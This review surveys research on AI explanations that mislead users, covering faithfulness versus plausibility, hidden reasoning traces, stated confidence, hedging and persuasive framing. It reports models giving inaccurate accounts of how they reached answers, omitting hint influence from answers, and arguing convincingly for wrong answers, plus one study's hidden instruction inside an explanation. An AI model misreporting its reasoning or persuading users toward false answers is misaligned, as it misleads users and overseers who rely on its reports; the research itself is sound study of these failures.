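# Detecting machine-generated explanations that mislead their users

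## What it means for an explanation to mislead

AI systems often give reasons along with their answers. For example, a chatbot might recommend a treatment and explain why, and a program that screens skin lesions might mark the part of the photograph that most influenced its diagnosis. People use these explanations to decide whether to accept the answer and to learn how the system works. An explanation misleads when it leaves its reader with a false belief about whether the answer is right or how the system reached it.

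*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a language model, a program that has learned to write by predicting text, is asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option A is "implausible" and option B is "plausible", the model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could well take one. When the options are swapped, the model picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throw-ins, not midfielders like Silva. The second answer is wrong, since any player on the pitch may take a throw-in, but its explanation reads as smoothly as the first, and someone who does not follow football would have little reason to doubt it.

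Nothing about Silva or football changed between the two questions. Only the order of the options did, and neither explanation mentions the order. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one pair of answers could differ by luck. A pattern over many questions is better evidence.)

### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as words in a review or regions of a photograph. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, a well-known method, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records what the system predicts for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions. The linear model's weights become the highlighting, so the highlighting is based on the system's measured behaviour. They tested LIME on classifiers that used at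 most ten features for any one input, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features.

An explanation that a language model writes after its answer has no such link to the computation behind the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) describes how, when a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts a new text, word by word, to fit the request. If that second run has no access to a record of the earlier computation, the new text cannot draw on it, and Sarkar concludes that such explanations are outputs like any other. Asking for the answer and reasons in a single prompt may make the response more coherent, but it does not supply the missing record. Nothing therefore guarantees that the explanation is correct, and experiments are needed to find out how often it is.

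Written explanations can also imitate highlighting. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a purchase from the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful." The model can set out its steps, list the words that supposedly decided its prediction, or describe a different review that would have reversed it. All three are self-explanations, texts in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. The list of words looks like LIME's output, but the model wrote it as text, and no procedure measured how much each word influenced the prediction.

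A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. The trace can influence the answer because the model reads it while composing the answer, whereas text written afterwards cannot. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a trace should not be read as a transcript of the model's computation, because the steps may form a valid path to the solution without being the path the model took, and they may omit factors that decided the answer.

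Users of the leading commercial models mostly do not see the raw trace. When OpenAI released its o1 models, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company would hide the trace and show a model-generated summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor a trace that it had not trained to please anyone. OpenAI still offers developers only an optional summary. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text and that a different model writes the summary, so readers see one model's description of another model's account of its reasoning.

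A model's reasoning trace and its answer text can disagree. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that some models acknowledged the influence of a hint in their traces but left it out of the answer text, and several of them almost always did so. A finding about traces therefore does not carry over to the explanations users read.

### False answers and false accounts

The Silva explanation supports a false answer, and it also misreports how the model decided. Either failure can occur without the other.

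An explanation can mislead even when the answer it accompanies is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, a parallel path computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When a user asks the model how it did this, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. A user who checks the arithmetic will find no error but will still be misled about how the model adds. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

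A model can give a wrong answer and a true account of how it reached it. This would have happened in the football case if the model had really relied on a rule that only goalkeepers and defenders take throw-ins. Its explanation would have reported its decision correctly and still supported a falsehood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built a real case by training an image classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow.

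The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing the highlighting, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world; afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for its decisions rose from 12 to 25. The highlighting accurately showed a poor basis for the predictions, and this made most of the students wary. But they knew why snow is a poor sign of a wolf. A reader who thought it a fairly good sign could have seen the same highlighting and believed a wrong prediction. Whether an explanation misleads therefore depends on its reader as well as its content. Researchers can also cause the failures separately, by altering a system's predictions or only its explanations.

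### Plausible, faithful, deceptive

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the model's output. It is plausible if it seems convincing, whether or not it is true or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two. As an example of the danger, they described a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can also give good grounds for an answer without being faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, in which a correct argument for solving a task is "independent of a model decision-making process".

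A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing, so they will accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The highlighting helps them even though none of it accurately reports what the model did. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

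People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness by experimenting on the model, and even then they must rely on proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness.

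Agarwal and colleagues argue that current training favours plausibility. Models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, and both push them towards text that people find sensible. Neither process compares an explanation with the computation behind it. This would explain much of the unintentionally misleading text that models produce.

In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl call an explanation's unplanned harmful effects "pitfalls". For example, an explanation may unintentionally lead users to act against their own interests. They distinguish pitfalls from "dark patterns", which are designed to trick users, but note that anyone who knows of a pitfall can use it to trick users deliberately. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a common pitfall, the illusion of understanding, in which users believe they understand a model's logic when they do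 not.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no sign of one inside the model. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they may have missed it. If there was no calculation, the claim is misleading whether or not there was a purpose behind it.

A misleading explanation is deceptive only if the system produces it because it was told to mislead or because misleading the reader helps it achieve a goal. Nothing suggests that the Silva explanation was deceptive, so a detector that looked only for signs of a deceptive purpose would miss it.

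### Measuring the effect on a reader

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. People may distrust a system and still take its answer to save time. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases.

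A count of wrong answers accepted does not reveal why a reader accepted them. The reader may be poor at telling right from wrong, or may simply accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these. Call it a hit when the reader accepts a right answer and a false alarm when the reader accepts a wrong one. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

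where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: z of 50 per cent is 0, and z of 84 per cent is about 1. The theory supposes that right answers strike the reader as more convincing on average than wrong ones, with the two sets of impressions forming bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and it is 0 for a reader who cannot tell right from wrong at all. The criterion, c, is the reader's threshold for accepting, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means a reader inclined to accept, and a positive c one inclined to reject.

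Take an invented reader who judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, without explanations and then with them.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80 | 40 | about 1.10 | about −0.29 |
| With explanations | 90 | 57 | about 1.11 | about −0.73 |

In the first row, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.253 and c is minus half of 0.842 − 0.253. In the second row, the z values are 1.282 and 0.176. If a study reported only the share of right answers accepted, the explanations would appear to help, even though the reader has become more willing to accept answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

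Whether that does harm depends on what the system gets right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the reader's share of correct decisions falls from 70 to 66.5 per cent. If 80 per cent of the system's answers are right, the same change raises it from 76 to about 81 per cent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for people who check AI-assisted work. Restated for accepting answers, it tells the reader to accept when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to arise from a right answer as from a wrong one, where

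β* = [P(wrong) / P(right)] × [(value of rejecting a wrong answer + cost of accepting one) / (value of accepting a right answer + cost of rejecting one)]

A reader has reason to be lenient when a system is very reliable and strict when its errors would have serious consequences. The raw accuracy of the reader's judgments reflects these factors as well as the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some scores of error verifiability (how far an explanation lets a reader tell whether its answer is correct) therefore give right and wrong answers equal weight.

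Real readers may differ from the invented one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of people taking advice from AI and looked at the cases where the person's own judgement differed from the system's. People switched to the system's answer in 34 per cent of cases when it was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Under the formulas, those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means weak discrimination, and a c of roughly +0.6, which means a reluctance to accept the system's answer. Part of that reluctance comes from leaving out every case where the person and the system already agreed, so these rates can't be compared directly with rates from studies that count differently. Four of the datasets also included explanations, mostly highlighting and examples, and in those Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d′ or c.

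Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often they would agree if they labelled independently, each using each label at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen misleading explanation a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures how well the detector separates the two kinds of explanation across all possible thresholds.

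## How length, fluency and stated confidence change what users believe

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and researchers can use those probabilities to measure the model's confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the text, so they have to use its length, its smoothness and phrases such as "I am sure" to judge whether the answer is likely to be right. Most experiments on these cues find that they change how confident readers feel without making readers much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

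### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the reader's. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on 350 multiple-choice exam questions each, and GPT-4o mini on 336 short-answer trivia questions. All three models are older and much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

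For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For the trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". They chose questions that spread this confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the models were wrong more often than usual. GPT-4o correctly answered 85 per cent of a larger trivia sample but 63 per cent of the questions that people saw.

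In the first experiment, 122 American adults each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the probabilities match how often the answers are right. It sorts the estimates into bands, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers there:

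ECE = Σ (number of estimates in the band / total number) × |average confidence − share right|

A reader who gives every answer a 90 per cent chance of being right, when only 60 per cent are, has an ECE of 0.30. The second score, AUC, is the AUROC from the previous section. Here it measures how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

The calibration gap is the difference between the model's ECE and its readers' ECE. The discrimination gap is the same difference in AUC. The "matched wording" columns below show results from a later step, in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

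| | ECE: model | ECE: readers, ordinary explanations | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, ordinary explanations | AUC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

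The discrimination gap is large for all three models. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. The calibration gap is less consistent. Readers were badly overconfident on the exam questions, but the gap on the trivia was only 0.024, partly because GPT-4o's own confidence was too low there. People who thought they knew a subject well judged GPT-3.5's answers about as poorly as everyone else, with an AUC of 0.600 against 0.579.

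### Longer and surer explanations

In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to explain their answers at length, briefly or not at all. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The versions without reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine.

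Surer wording raised readers' confidence in every model's answers, and so did longer explanations. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short explanations against none. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC, which measures this discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference.

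The long versions also contained more reasons, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of arguments. The confidence instructions also changed more than the tone. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", but carts that are stuck together must move in the same direction.

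### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In that experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used the existing ratings to simulate what would happen if the two matched, so that a model with low internal confidence wrote "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to confidence scores of 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" to scores above that and up to 0.75, and "sure" to anything higher. They then kept only the ratings where the wording a person had seen matched this rule.

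As the table shows, both gaps narrowed. The improvement is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best scores on these same ratings. But averaged across all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUC was 0.649 and their ECE 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. The result also held in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. This rewriting mostly left the reasoning unchanged, so the improvement did not depend on invented doubts like the one about the carts.

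No participant used a system whose hedges were reliable. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the hedges, which would make the benefit larger than the simulation's estimate.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it did not improve the accuracy of the answers they chose themselves on the exam questions after reading the explanation. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Learning that answer C is doubtful does not tell a reader which of the other three is correct. Matched wording should help more when the reader can look the answer up or ask an expert.

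Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write more confidently than their own probabilities warrant, though their experiments test neither. First, people may prefer detailed, assured explanations, which training on human preferences then reinforces. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Who says "I'm not sure"

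Most later work on hedging builds on an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine. Some responses hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), some hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but…") and some didn't hedge.

First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, this gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that first-person hedges work better, because the effects of the two kinds of hedge may not differ reliably from each other.

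Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, to right answers as well as wrong ones, so users couldn't tell from a hedge which answers to doubt. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from a more general wariness, perhaps because wary users checked other sources. If the search engine had been right more often, the same wariness could have made users less accurate.

Small differences in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia game, using several dozen phrases to introduce answers. Only 4 per cent of people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's", 88 per cent for "I'm sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The answers did not come from a real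 model, so players had little besides the phrase to judge by, and its effect was probably larger than it would be alongside a full explanation.

Models have tended to use the confident end of this range. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models hedged little, apparently because they leaned towards answers that sounded helpful and decisive. In one of those studies, from 2023, models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94 per cent, whatever the quality of the explanation. (Whether such statements reflect anything inside the model is a separate problem.) *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the research beyond English, and *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* extends it beyond hedges, with an experiment on 308 people that examined explanations, sources and inconsistencies.

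Systems can also state their confidence as a number. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed people scores beside explanations written by models that answer questions about images. Every score was labelled "AI Confidence that the explanation is accurate", but the method of calculating it varied. When the scores were better calibrated, users made more accurate decisions and showed less overreliance. Calibration error accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in each. This figure is rough because it rests on a handful of scoring methods, but it suggests that stated confidence helps people when it is accurate.

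### What happens when an explanation appears

Unlike the work above, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it comes with, by revealing them one at a time. Its 27 participants worked on up to 16 visual puzzles each, where every puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. They knew the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past.

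| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. The rise in confidence was small, a fifth of a point, and the sample was small too. The figures also combine text explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced a different model, so the rise cannot be attributed to fluent prose alone.

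*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared text explanations with other formats. Participants read data about university students, such as grades and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the AI gave no explanation, highlighted the important data, showed it in a bar chart or described it in text. The analysis covered 283 people.

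When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 43 per cent of the time. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, and bar charts by about 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. These estimates are very imprecise, with a range for text of about 2 to 22.

Text had much more influence on people who had no experience with AI. Among them, 77 per cent switched when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The previous section's formulas give a d′ of about 0.1 and a c of about −0.7, which means these people were very willing to accept the AI's answer and almost unable to tell when they should. Among people with experience, the rates were 51 and 37 per cent, giving a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.2. Bar charts still led the experienced group to abandon a correct first choice 59 per cent of the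 time, more often than any other display did.

The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it combines two rounds of data collection. In the first round, which tested no explanation and highlighting, they scripted the AI's predictions. In the second, which tested text and charts, they used a real statistical model. Some of the difference between the formats may therefore come from the change of system. The comparison between text and charts is more reliable because both were tested in the second round, and their estimates were close.

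Many participants cannot have read the explanations closely. In 45 per cent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation together. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87 per cent of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first choice on that question, which gave them little reason to read on.

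### Good explanations that do not help

A well-written explanation may contain nothing that helps with the decision. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers throughout. The results are therefore at best a hint about human users.

A language model wrote short explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, based on the numerical contribution of each input. Explanations of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. In five experiments, the new explanations did not significantly improve readers' accuracy on any task overall.

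One experiment included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Readers had to estimate how far off each forecast was.

| | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text said, but their data only weakly support this. The right explanation clearly raised confidence, the placebo's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the two did not reliably differ. All the changes were around a tenth of a point.

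The largest effect came when the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts, making past consumption look far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense. When asked whether each forecast was reliable, readers caught 30 per cent of the unreliable ones without explanations and only 15 per cent with them.

The explanations seem to have made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, with little change in how well they told good forecasts from bad. Lukassen and colleagues instead describe the result as a loss of the ability to detect bad forecasts. But readers who saw explanations also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts, 98.3 per cent instead of 95. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 both with and without explanations, while the response criterion (c) moved from about −1.1 to −1.6. The explanations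 still did harm, because readers caught only half as many of the unreliable forecasts.

### Where explanations helped or made no difference

Cohen and colleagues found the opposite of their puzzle result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They divided 80 people into four groups and showed every group answers from ChatGPT-5, 60 per cent of which were right. People who saw only the answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right. Those who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5 per cent, better than people who saw explanations written by experts (55.5 per cent) and better than the model itself.

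The explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent and correction of wrong answers from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent, so they did more than make people willing to agree. A likely reason is that an LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can check a written explanation against it step by step, which is harder to do with a description of shapes. Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

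In other settings, explanations had little effect either way. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same user study.

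The three groups used the AI's verdict 58, 52 and 54 per cent of the time, differences small enough to be chance. The study also found no effect on people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system. All three groups were about equally able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 1.0 in each, calculated from how often they used right and wrong verdicts.

Among people without a written explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking without making the decisions worse, probably in part because the evidence was easy to reach. An explanation may have more influence where the evidence is harder to reach.

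People used the AI's verdict 63 per cent of the time when its stated certainty was above 50 per cent, and 47 per cent of the time when it was below. But there were only eight claims, each with a fixed certainty, so the difference may have arisen because the high-certainty claims were easier to believe.

Stated confidence mattered much less to the trivia experts in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). In 24 matches, teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. For one type of question, the team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers collected 1,440 of these decisions and used video of the matches to note what the players said had persuaded them.

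The agents' stated confidence was a weak predictor of whether teams switched answers, and players cited it in only about 2 per cent of revisions. It was also a poor guide, since teams that followed it were right only slightly more than half the time. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent said carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other said nitrogen with 87 per cent. The team kept its original answer of nitrogen, which was correct.

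Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations pointed to specific clues in the question. In one match, an agent agreed with the players' answer at 95 per cent confidence, while another disagreed at 80 per cent. The players correctly switched to the second agent's answer because its explanation cited the wording of the question.

The players sometimes judged explanations less well. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks predicted with 70 per cent accuracy which of two explanations they would choose, but it was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Gor and colleagues also observed the matches without controlling what the agents wrote, so they can't show that citing clues caused the better decisions. Stronger agents may both cite more clues and give better answers.

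Unlike most of the people in the hedging experiments, these experts knew the subject, could compare two agents, and saw the agents make mistakes over several rounds. When an agent gave an absurd answer with 90 per cent confidence, its team soon learned not to trust that number. Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question has none of these advantages, and is more likely to believe it when it says "I'm sure".

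### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. The proposed mechanism is that readers treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true, without asking where the ease comes from. The habit makes some sense in everyday life, because people have often met true statements before, and familiar statements are easier to take in. But a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Readers who rely on ease are therefore likely to believe more of both, without getting better at telling them apart.

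Several of the results above fit that pattern, but other explanations would fit them too. Lukassen and colleagues hypothesize that readers treat fluent text as a sign of credibility. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers process explanations shallowly and take length as a sign of accuracy. They cite a 2023 study of peer review by Alexander Goldberg and colleagues, in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained no more information.

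Length and ease of reading are different cues, and they can have opposite effects on trust. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted a 115-word explanation more than a 34-word one, even though the longer one takes more effort to read. This is evidence that length, or the number of reasons, increases trust, but it gives little direct support to the idea that people trust explanations because they are easy to read.

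The other experiments do not isolate fluency either. Spillner and colleagues kept the information the same across text, charts and highlighting, but the text was longer, and people took about four times as long to make their final choice with text as with no explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found a smaller difference with AI advice on diagnoses such as pneumonia, where decisions took 43 seconds with text and 36 without any explanation. Warren and colleagues compared two kinds of written explanation of equal length, but the explanations were about different things. The placebo used by Lukassen and colleagues comes closest to separating content from style, since the same models wrote the mismatched texts under the same length limit. But the readers were machines, and there was no awkwardly written version for comparison.

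None of these studies tested fluency directly by giving people easy and difficult versions of the same explanation, with the same reasons, length and stated confidence. The evidence that stated confidence changes belief is much stronger, because Kim and colleagues varied it at random and Steyvers and colleagues found the effect with three models.

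## How tone, evidence and argument win acceptance for false answers

An explanation can also persuade through the sources it cites, its tone towards the reader and the argument it makes. Researchers usually study these features by having a language model argue for a wrong answer, then measuring how far people believe it. These experiments test how persuasive such explanations can be, but not how often models produce them in ordinary use.

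### Early work on persuasive strategies

In an early experiment, described in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, picked the second-best answer to each, and had a model defend it as correct. When asked what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 defended "trouble" on the grounds that governments face many problems that slow their decisions.

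Paid annotators rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The ratings were also noisy, since the averages for the same answers ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 before anyone had read an explanation, a wider difference than any of the three increases. Many of the answers were also not very wrong, since a 3 meant that the answer was acceptable and another was about as good.

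The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasive strategies in the explanations: exaggerated confidence, appeals to authority, selective evidence, selective facts, logical fallacies, favourable comparison with the other options, reframing of the question, analogies, detailed scenarios and complex inference. On the everyday questions, 79 to 90 per cent of explanations compared the answer favourably with the others, and 67 to 79 per cent used evidence selectively. At most 5 per cent appealed to authority.

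Reframing was most common in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where it appeared in more than 90 per cent of explanations. In one case, the first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and mentioned a dirt path. The second said only that two boys were throwing pebbles into water, so it follows from the first. GPT-4's explanation justified the wrong label, "neutral", on the grounds that the second sentence left out the boys' clothes and the dirt path. Those omissions would matter if the task were to write a complete summary, but they don't affect whether the second sentence follows from the first.

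Ajwani and colleagues did not test which strategies changed people's ratings or count the strategies in explanations of right answers. Good explanations of right answers also select supporting facts and compare the options, so these strategies are not in themselves a warning sign.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied the features of explanations. They recruited 205 people from an American university and an online work platform, and gave each of them 40 exam-style multiple-choice questions. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, written by the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based the rating on.

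The explanations differed in four ways.

| Dimension | Versions | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | What-if cases, decisive features, analogies and examples, step-by-step derivation, stated uncertainty, reframing | Simple rationale |
| Evidence type | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs | General concepts |
| Communication style | Flattering and agreeable, empathetic | Neutral |
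| Presentation | Visual emphasis, such as bullet points or bold text | Ordinary prose |

The main measure is the trust gap, which Fan and colleagues call the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a framing s, meaning one choice from each row of the table,

ΔT(q, s) = mean trust with the framed explanation − mean trust with the plain explanation

The framed explanation supports a wrong answer and the plain one supports the right answer. A gap of zero means people trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more.

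| Main basis for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust in AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.38 | 4.75 |

Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers slightly less than right ones, with ratings 0.37 points lower on average. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is roughly equivalent to a d′ of 0.2, which is very weak discrimination between right and wrong answers.

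When people said they relied on the explanation, their trust was almost the same for right and wrong answers, and the small difference could be due to chance. When they relied on prior knowledge, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who judge by the explanation cannot detect the error.

The study probably exaggerates the contrast between these groups, because participants named the basis for their rating after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised an answer as wrong would naturally credit prior knowledge, so the explanation group contains mostly ratings from people who had noticed nothing wrong. The result suggests that people with only the explanation to go on could not tell right answers from wrong ones, but it does not show that relying on explanations made anyone worse at it.

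### Separating framing from correctness

The framed explanations always supported wrong answers and the plain ones always supported right answers, so the trust gap combines the effect of a wrong answer, which should lower trust, with the effect of persuasive framing, which may raise it. The overall gap of −0.37 could mean that framing did nothing and people were only slightly sensitive to errors, or that people were quite sensitive to errors and framing kept them from noticing most of them. The study would have needed plain explanations of wrong answers and framed explanations of right ones to distinguish these possibilities.

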